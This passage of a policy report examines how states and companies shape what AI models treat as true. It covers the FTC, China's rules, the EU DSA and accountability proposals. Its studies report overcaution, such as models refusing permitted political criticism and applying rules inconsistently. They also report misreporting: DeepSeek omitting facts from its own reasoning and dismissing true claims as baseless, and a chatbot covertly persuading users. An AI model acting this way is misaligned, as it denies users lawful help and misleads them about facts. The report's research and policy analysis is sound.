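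Colorado's AI law doesn't appear to require models to be truthful or neutral. The state rewrote it in 2026, before the original version took effect. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say that from January 1, 2027, it will cover systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and medical care. Developers will have to supply documentation, and businesses that use the systems will have to notify the people affected. The law excludes AI that isn't intended for such decisions, so it shouldn't affect what ChatGPT tells a user about the test-score gap.

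Even a stricter state law would not necessarily conflict with Section 5. Sayyed points out that deception is a mismatch between what a company says and what its product does. If a company adjusted its model to satisfy Colorado and told its customers it had done so, the FTC's disclosure rule would protect it.

The FTC also lacks the power to settle the question with a policy statement, which describes how an agency plans to enforce the law and binds nobody else. In 2005 the FCC issued a policy statement on internet access, and three years later it relied on those principles in an order against Comcast, a cable company that had interfered with file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because Congress had given the FCC no authority for it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that Executive Order 14365 separately calls for a bill to override state AI laws,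 which the government would hardly need if the FTC could override them alone.

Civil rights groups dispute the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, which had nothing to do with their qualifications. Correcting this improved the recommendations. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy. Removing a misleading signal improves predictions. Forcing equal results can worsen them if the groups differ in what the system is predicting, and the FTC considered only this possibility.

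The ACLU also distinguishes speech from conduct. A landlord who uses software to turn away Black applicants is discriminating, and the First Amendment doesn't protect the discrimination just because the software produces text or a score. A state therefore has much more freedom to regulate a tenant-screening tool than a chatbot's account of the history of housing discrimination.

The free-market R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) is the most sympathetic to the FTC on this point. It counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills, mostly in the states, and argues that because developers can't build fifty versions of a model, the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone. But it calls on Congress to fix this and opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by federal agencies.

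### A legal duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute propose a quite different legal duty, which would require developers to reduce "careless speech" and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. Careless speech means answers that sound helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be small, but they expect the errors to accumulate and gradually damage science, education and shared knowledge. They found that European law imposed only limited duties of truthfulness, mostly confined to particular sectors, and they want this one to be broader.

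Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's proposal nearly reverses the FTC's approach. The FTC exempts hallucinations and targets deliberate steering, while they are most concerned about unintended errors. The table applies both proposals, and Sayyed's narrower version of the FTC's, to four cases. No court has tested any of these proposals, so the entries are estimates.

| Case | FTC proposal | Sayyed's version | Duty of truth |
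|---|---|---|---|
| A model invents a medical study | Exempt as honest error | Exempt as honest error | The main target |
| A company secretly tells its model to ignore critics of its owner | Probably deceptive | Deceptive if the company made a checkable claim about its sources | Probably a breach if the answers mislead |
| A model denies that vaccines cause autism and cites the large studies | Depends on what the FTC regards as accurate | No violation | Complies |
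| A model names racism as the only cause of the test-score gap | Probably deceptive if the developer secretly trained it to | No violation unless it contradicts a checkable claim | Probably a breach, because the answer hides the uncertainty |

The duty of truth avoids some of the objections to the FTC's proposal. It is much less open to the charge of viewpoint discrimination because it names no disfavoured ideas, and it doesn't depend on what consumers expect. A legislature would have to enact it, so no agency would be claiming a power it lacks. But the case for the duty depends on a forecast that small errors will add up to serious harm, and there is still little evidence for that forecast.

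A legal duty to be truthful only partly escapes the objection that governments shouldn't be arbiters of truth. A regulator can check whether a company tests its model, corrects known errors and makes sure the model's citations exist, without ruling on any disputed claim. But to punish a company for a particular answer, the regulator needs its own view of what is true. Democratic processes can help write the rules for handling disputed evidence, but they can't establish where COVID-19 came from, and the question of whether euthanasia is acceptable has no true answer for a regulator to enforce.

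In the United States, a duty to be truthful in every answer would probably be unconstitutional if courts treat a model's output as protected speech. It would punish falsehood without requiring proof of fraud or of harm to anyone in particular, which is the kind of law *Alvarez* rejected. European courts could more easily uphold such a duty, because the European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict speech for certain purposes if the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. They would weigh the burden on developers against the benefit to the public, and a duty to check citations would be easier to justify than a duty to reach the right conclusion.

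Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell draw partly on a German case about Google's autocomplete feature, which had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" after a businessman's name. In 2013 Germany's highest civil court ruled that Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance but had to act once it knew that one violated someone's rights. A company has little to do under such a rule until somebody complains, and the court then has to judge only one claim about one person. The rule would be harder to apply to vaccines or the laboratory question, because nobody is personally wronged as the businessman was. A legislature would have to give someone else the right to complain, and a court or regulator would then have to rule on the science.

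## What happens when a state decides what models must treat as true?

Since August 2023, China has required companies to submit public chatbots for a government security assessment, and it punishes companies that break its content rules. This makes China the best place to see how a state's judgments about truth affect a model. The European Union also regulates large online services, but it requires them to manage risks and leaves most judgments about particular claims to the companies.

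### China's rules

In 2023, seven Chinese central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures cover AI services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company or university uses only internally. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official set of national values. Their models may not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, undermines social stability or spreads "fake and harmful information".

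The same article requires providers to make their answers more accurate and reliable. On most subjects, a model can do this without harming the nation's image. But an accurate account of how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 harms that image, and the measures don't specify which duty comes first.

A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model to correct it and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can require the company to explain its training data and labelling rules. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

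The detailed tests are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and failures in sensitive services such as medical information. Companies must discard any data source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content. They must also maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and banks of test questions, updated monthly.

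| What the test checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% pass |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last requirement matters most for truth judgments. The questions a model should answer have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused to discuss China at all would fail. Developers therefore have to teach their models acceptable answers. However, companies probably write these questions themselves, which weakens the requirement. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experimental study by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, points out that a model could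 pass and still refuse many harmless questions that touch on sensitive subjects.

In the standard, the state names broad categories rather than listing false claims. Each company works out which claims fall into those categories and faces penalties if it is too lenient, which encourages companies to block too much. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

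Companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei also helped to write the standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard's accuracy rule asks developers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Mainstream perception is an odd measure of truth in a country where state control of the press has already shaped what most people perceive.

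The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, has audited models for their answers to politically sensitive questions. Pan and Xu describe a 2025 campaign in which the developer BaiChuan gave up "questionable data sources". The Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) reported in a notice of November 20, 2026, that 1,245 generative AI services had completed its filing process, about twice as many as a year earlier. Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on a model already on file.

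### When Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each in most cases. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had suppressed. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

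*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked models' answers on a wide range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. But DeepSeek's refusals clustered on subjects such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

Newer models show the same pattern. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) counts explicit refusals in English:

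| Model | Refused, requests about China | Refused, requests about foreign countries |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% |

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of the requests involving these claims. Some blocking happens outside the model. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before its model could respond. DW, the German broadcaster, saw DeepSeek's app write a 662-word answer in English on Taiwan's status, then delete it seconds later and suggest a change of subject. People who download a model avoid such filters, but its training still affects its answers.

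### When they give a false or substitute answer

Users who get a refusal know that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a false answer gives them no such warning. Pan and Xu measured false answers separately from refusals by counting responses that left out every key part of the correct answer. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the American range, so the gap between Chinese and American models is much less consistent here than in refusals.

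That measure combines several kinds of failure. Some answers disputed the question. For example, one model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main fact, as in an account of internet policy that never mentioned censorship. A few were made up, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Such an invention could be an ordinary hallucination, caused by training data from which censors had already removed the name.

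*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) describes a way to detect some deliberate omissions. DeepSeek's reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the study compares that working with the final answer. Only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics produced an error or an empty reply. Much more often, the answer left out or reworded facts that were in the working, sometimes using official language. A lack of information can't explain those cases, because the model had just produced the facts.

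In some answers, chatbots go further and call a true claim false. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen on about 30 topics, reports that the chatbots dismissed some documented facts as "baseless speculation". This is the closest Chinese equivalent to a designated falsehood, except that the rejected claims are true.

The US government has measured how often AI models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by the US standards agency NIST, reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models did. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security,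 Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed these narratives at a rate of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

The rates behind "four times as many" are therefore fairly low. The agency also has an interest in the result. Its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and American officials decided which narratives counted as misleading. But the academic studies also found a difference in the same direction, which makes the finding easier to believe.

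A model's answers often depend on the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. The *Controlling information* test found almost no difference between languages, but it used far fewer questions.

To test whether the effect reaches questions unrelated to China, CEIAS put the same 40 questions about each of 37 places to four Chinese models in April 2026. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised Chinese diplomacy "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". On the ten most affected topics, such material displaced much of the content in 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin answers. Qwen's rate was roughly 14% in both languages, while Kimi's was 41% in English and 83%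 in Mandarin.

Such answers may contain no false sentences, but they don't answer the question. CEIAS used Claude to score the responses, asked each question only once per language, and reached the models through an intermediary that may add its own instructions. The percentages are therefore rough, but the example answers are striking even without them.

### Do the rules cause this?

Pan and Xu don't claim that state rules cause Chinese models to refuse more often. The models also learn from different text, and their makers have different customers. But on 30 less sensitive questions, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models shrank sharply, which wouldn't happen if the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 measures took effect, also refused least, but it came out of a university, which could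 be the reason instead.

A state can also influence models it doesn't regulate. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They traced part of this to Chinese state media in the training data. According to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT's English answer to the researchers was that China is not generally considered a democracy, while its Chinese answer was that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that any government had tried to influence chatbots this way. State media had published the text for human readers, and developers collected it along with other training data.

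### Western models and foreign rulers

The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that Meta set up, and funds through a trust, to review the company's decisions about posts. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and published the results that July in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place it named four targets, such as the head of state and the government. Two of its seven prompts asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The rest asked for opinions or for material involving violence. The Board sent each request to each model five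 times, in English and from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 responses.

The models refused 14% of requests for criticism in the permissive places and 34% in the restrictive ones. The average conceals large differences:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
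| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

When asked five times per leader for a flyer criticising them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one every time for Donald Trump and King Charles. It refused every time for King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia and Xi Jinping. Some of these refusals cited a rule against targeting any political leader, which the model hadn't applied to Trump.

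The Board could not establish why this happened. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, when it refused to criticise the Thai king. This suggests it may have been following Thai law, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing. If Google had decided to apply Thai law worldwide, it would presumably have done so in both models.

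The results for Taiwan also count against a purely legal explanation. Taiwan is a democracy where people may criticise the president, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned from its training text to treat anything related to a dispute with China as sensitive.

Caution about users' safety probably explains part of the pattern. Models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer can get someone arrested. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. The flyer prompt began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably treat the flyer as meant for use there, for example in Bangkok, where handing it out might mean prison.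 The Board's prompts didn't describe the case it worries about, a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to criticise China.

The study establishes that several widely used models treated rulers differently in a way their makers hadn't announced. After the Board allowed for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for others. The plausible range is wide, from 2.8 to 27, because the study covered only ten places. The Board tested the models directly rather than through the apps most people use, and companies have since replaced many of those models. In *InfoOps Bench*, which used a different task, the newer Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of China-critical requests and 70% of harmless political ones.

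Claude's refusal to write a flyer governs speech because it makes one side of an argument harder to express, even though this refusal is also not a judgment about what is true. Claude did not deny that the Saudi government jails its critics.

### The European Union's approach

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess "systemic risks" that their services create or worsen, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

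The act contains no list of falsehoods. Most false claims are legal in Europe, though national laws make some exceptions, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial. A company that found its service was spreading the claim that vaccines cause autism could label it, rank it lower or show better sources beside it. The act does not require the company to reach any particular conclusion about the origin of COVID-19.

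Chatbots fit this law awkwardly because it was written for services that carry or find other people's content. The act most clearly covers a chatbot that is part of a platform the Commission has already designated as very large. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, mainly because Grok had produced sexualised images of real people. A chatbot that searches the web may also count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. The extra duties apply only after the Commission designates a service, and in early 2026 it was still assessing ChatGPT.

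Critics argue that the act leads companies to censor speech even though it doesn't order them to. In a July 2025 report, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argued that a company facing a huge fine for failing to reduce a vaguely defined risk will remove lawful political speech to be safe, and will often do so worldwide because one set of rules is cheaper to run than two.

The Commission answers that nothing in the act requires a company to remove lawful content. It adds that companies must assess harm to free expression as one of the risks, and that platforms make more than 99% of their moderation decisions on their own initiative, under their own terms. The first two points are correct, and they sharply distinguish the act from China's measures. The third doesn't show that those decisions are free of the act's influence, since a company may write stricter terms because it expects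 the regulator to ask about them.

The critics' worry applies more strongly to chatbots than to posts. If the act had covered a popular chatbot in early 2021, a cautious company could have listed the claim that COVID-19 was man-made as a public health risk and trained its model to reject it, without any order from the Commission. The company might have mentioned only "improved handling of health misinformation" in its risk report.

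### How a state's judgments differ from a company's

A state can deny users any alternative to models that follow its rules. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's answers can try Claude or Gemini, but a user in Shanghai who leaves Kimi for DeepSeek gets another model whose maker answers to the same regulator. The Chinese government is also judging claims about itself, so it clearly lacks independence. Users there may complain to the company or the authorities, but neither could easily uphold a complaint that the official account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown is false. The Commission also has great power over companies, but they can challenge its decisions in independent courts, and journalists can freely criticise those decisions.

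Chinese and American developers use much the same methods, though for different purposes. In both countries, company employees turn broad rules into decisions about particular claims, and users rarely see those decisions. A Chinese model trained to avoid the subject of Tibet and an American model trained to avoid partisan opinions can decline with the same short apology.

The effects also reach other countries in similar ways. A European firm that builds a product on a downloaded Chinese model does not have to follow Beijing's rules, but those rules may still shape the answers its customers get. The Oversight Board raises the same concern about American models. In either case, the firm may not find out unless it tests the model on the subjects its customers ask about.

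## Which accountability arrangements could work?

Most users can't test a model themselves, so they depend on whatever checks the developer accepts. Companies and researchers have tried or proposed several. None fully meets all five tests of legitimacy (competence, public reasons, contestability, correction and independence), but they fall short on different tests, so a company can use one to make up for the weaknesses of another.

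### Disclosure

A company can publish the rules it trains on, its system prompts, the sources its model searches and any list of claims it has designated as false. Few companies publish much of this. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) reports that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a stand-alone document of the values they train into their models. xAI publishes system prompts, and Google's rules are spread across several company documents.

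Published prompts are useful partly because companies edit them often. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces a week of changes to Grok's prompt in July 2025. Within days of deleting the line about politically incorrect claims, xAI added a similar one. It then told Grok to answer from "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. That edit suggests Grok had been drawing on Musk's opinions, which few users would have guessed.

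Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 people who use AI. Of these, 67.9% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, and another 21.1% said it depended on the situation, for example on whether the advice was medical or legal. Advocates often cite the combined figure of 89%. Most respondents (73%) also accepted that publishing prompts creates security risks, and 40% accepted that people could use the prompts as political weapons. Only 27% wanted to see the whole prompt, while 23% preferred a summary. The sample is small, and 44% of respondents used AI at least daily, so the general public may feel differently.

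Telling people what a chatbot has been instructed to do can also reduce its influence on their opinions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue for it. With no notice, opinions moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no real difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, which is the kind of notice that had no real effect in this study.

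The equivalent for a truth judgment would be a note beside the answer saying that the company trained or instructed the model to reject this claim, with a link to the company's reasons. The link matters because people may discount a correct answer once they know that somebody influenced it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect of such notices could fade as users get used to them, and that a company could write a misleading one. They want disclosures that bind the company and that auditors can check.

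A list of the claims a model is meant to treat as false would be the most useful thing to publish, since a virologist or a historian could check each entry. Some entries should stay private, because publishing a false accusation against a named person would repeat it. A company that relies on general rules has no list to publish, but it could post its model's answers to a fixed set of contested questions and date every change, so that users could compare old answers with new ones.

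American law could probably require some of this. McMullan and Frazier think the *Zauderer* standard for factual disclosures covers a law requiring companies to publish their rules, or to state whether the rules contain certain kinds of provisions. It would not cover a law requiring a company to label its model "unbiased". In 2014, a federal appeals court rejected a comparable label that regulators wanted, which would have made manufacturers state whether their minerals were "conflict free".

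Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation are open to requiring companies to disclose their system prompts but more cautious about requiring them to publish benchmark scores. Researchers who reviewed existing benchmarks found weaknesses in nearly all of them, so such a requirement might force companies to publish misleading numbers. The groups would still use benchmarks to check claims that companies choose to make.

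The first real test is in California, where AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law violates the First Amendment (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*). On March 4, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting the public's need for such information. CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule by the end of the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

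The ruling could affect every other disclosure law for AI. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) argues that such laws are easier to defend when they require facts, such as where the data came from, than when they require judgments, such as whether a model is biased. A list of designated falsehoods falls between the two. Its existence and contents are facts, but a court might compare a law requiring its publication to one requiring a newspaper to print its editors' notes.

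Even complete disclosure gives nobody outside the company the power to change an answer.

### Appeal and correction

McMullan and Frazier note that no independent body settles disputes over what the companies' rules mean. The nearest precedent is Meta's Oversight Board. Users can appeal to it, and its ruling on a post binds Meta, but Meta can reject its recommendations about general rules.

In 2021, its first full year, the Board issued 20 decisions and overturned Meta in 14. In one of the earliest, it ordered Facebook to restore a French post claiming that hydroxychloroquine could cure COVID-19. Facebook had removed the post as dangerous, but the Board found its misinformation rule too vague. But users had submitted more than a million appeals by the end of that year, so almost nobody who appealed got a ruling.

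A later case was closer to a dispute about a list of falsehoods. In July 2022, Meta asked the Board whether it should keep removing false claims about COVID-19. Nine months later, the Board found that Meta was removing about 80 distinct claims and recommended that it reassess each one. Meta dropped the rules in most countries in June 2023. The Board got Meta to reconsider a whole list, but only after Meta had asked for its advice, and more than three years into the pandemic. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending its American fact-checking programme, the Board could only criticise the announcement afterwards as hasty.

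An appeal against a model's answer would need a different design, because there is no single post to restore. It would have to cover the answers the model gives to anyone who asks sincerely, across many wordings of the question. Anyone should be able to appeal, including a scientist who has never used the model but whose work is dismissed in its answers. To keep the number of appeals manageable, the company could require each one to present new evidence or identify a specific mistake, and could start with the claims that users ask about most.

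Suppose that in February 2021 a popular chatbot had treated the claim that COVID-19 was man-made as false, on the same day and for the same reasons as Facebook. An appeal might have gone like this:

1. The company publishes the standing answer, the evidence for it and the bodies it consulted, including the World Health Organization.
2. On March 30, 2021, the head of WHO says publicly that all hypotheses about the virus's origin remain on the table. A biologist files an appeal the same day, arguing that a body the company relied on no longer supports calling the claim debunked.
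3. The company adds a note to the answer that the claim is under review.
4. A panel splits the claim into an engineered virus and an accident with a natural one. Its members include virologists and a specialist in laboratory safety, and none has worked on or funded the research in Wuhan.
5. The panel rules that most experts consider engineering unlikely but have not disproved it, that an accident is unresolved, and that China is withholding records that could help. It publishes its reasons and any dissent.
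6. The company changes the system prompt that day and adds the ruling to the next round of training. It then tests the model with many versions of the question, since a model could learn the new answer for one phrasing and keep the old one for another.

The panel's deadline largely determines whether the appeal is worth having.

| Route | Date of new answer | Days the old answer stood |
|---|---|---|
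| Panel with a 14-day limit | April 13, 2021 | 64 |
| Oversight Board's expedited limit (30 days) | April 29, 2021 | 80 |
| What Facebook did, with no appeal | May 26, 2021 | 107 |
| Oversight Board's standard limit (90 days) | June 28, 2021 | 140 |

At the Board's ordinary pace, the appeal would have finished a month after Facebook reversed its decision on its own. A 14-day panel would have finished 43 days before that reversal. At 20,000 questions a day, that would mean 860,000 fewer wrong answers.

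The same panel could also decline to change a model's conclusion. When the CIA came to favour a laboratory origin for COVID-19 in January 2025 without any new intelligence, the panel could have added the agency's view to the answer and left the conclusion as it was. The ability to refuse matters because organised groups will file appeals too, and some officials will want their own announcements to settle the question.

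Most users who saw the old answer will never learn of the correction. A company could notify account holders who had asked about the claim, but it would have to search their past conversations, which many would dislike.

### Public participation

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the best-known experiment in public participation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The sample matched the country by age, gender, income and region, though the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 proposals remained after the team removed duplicates and nonsense.

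The researchers didn't simply count votes. Software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and each statement received a score for agreement across the groups:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A has twice as many members as group B. If 98% of A and 40% of B support a statement, it has 79% support overall but scores only 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.39. The team kept statements that scored above about 0.72. It chose that cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own.

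About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution placed more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer, while the model trained on the public constitution explained why the landing was real. The public model also declined more often to give opinions on political questions. It showed less social bias than the Anthropic model in all nine categories tested and did about as well at mathematics and general knowledge.

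A thousand people with no special training wrote rules that made the model's answers firmer on facts and more restrained on politics, without having to vote on individual facts such as whether the moon landing happened. But the researchers chose what to remove and how to reword the rest, and they had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its rules. They also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflicted.

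*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' support partly answers this, since a small group can block a statement it dislikes. But a small group still can't get its own principle adopted unless the larger group agrees.

Two years later, OpenAI tried a different method, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts, then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by following the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Two of those three areas involve truth judgments, so the average overstates agreement on the questions where legitimacy matters most.

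After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final wording with the participants, and it acknowledged that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough. On Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", this was consultation, because the company was free to ignore the public's advice. Anthropic also kept control in its experiment, although it later added a principle on disability rights from the public's constitution to its own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that companies have explored such methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

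*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer proposal for national AI models, with Denmark as its example, that would record disagreement instead of averaging it away. A deliberative body would mark each provision of a public constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision would include both the majority's and the minority's wording, with a record of who supported each and why. Auditors could then see whether the same community was repeatedly in the minority and, if so, ask whether one side had captured the process.

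This scheme would suit euthanasia well but not the origin of COVID-19, because Beltoft and colleagues reserve "contested" for disputes about values and exclude factual disputes that evidence could settle. Evidence could settle where the virus came from, but China hasn't released it. The scheme therefore needs another label for factual questions that are not yet settled.

So far, the only test of the process is a computer simulation. In it, the constitution stayed stable when half the participating citizens had bad intentions, as long as three-quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. Meeting that condition is much of the problem, because people who want to control a model's answers would try to control appointments to that body.

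### Agreement across divides

X's Community Notes applies a similar principle to individual claims, and at a much larger scale. Volunteers rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Software then looks for the numbers that best fit this formula:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates viewpoints only from how raters rate notes, so no one declares a party. If raters on one side like a note and raters on the other side don't, the last term accounts for the difference, and the note's helpfulness score, the third term, stays low. X shows the note only if that score reaches about 0.40.

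Suppose the overall average is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either −1 or +1. Both sides rate note A at 0.8, which gives it a helpfulness of 0.5, so X displays it. One side rates note B at 1.0 and the other at 0.2. Its helpfulness is 0.3, so it stays hidden. Even if nine in ten of note B's raters came from the side that liked it, giving it a higher simple average (0.92) than note A's, the formula would still hide it. (X's version adds a correction that makes it more cautious when a note has few ratings.)

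The notes that pass are usually accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely correct, as they reported in *JAMA* in 2024. But notes typically appear about 15 hours after the post, when most of its audience has already seen it. Most proposed notes also never reach the public. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that this happened to more than 90% of 1.76 million proposed notes. Many were duplicates or poor, but others were accurate notes on divisive subjects that couldn't win support from both sides.

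An AI company could collect ratings of its model's standing answers and score them the same way. This would work for the wording of an answer about test scores, where a version that both sides accept is probably fairer than one that only sociologists like. On vaccines and autism, the two sides might never agree. X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to give the user some answer. Cross-party approval is therefore a good reason to trust an answer, but a company shouldn't withdraw an answer that rests on strong evidence just because it lacks that approval.

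### Independent evaluators

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed two kinds of institution to check what AI systems assert. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on particular statements afterwards, when somebody challenged them. Other organisations could try to provoke falsehoods from released systems and publish the results, much as consumer groups publish car tests.

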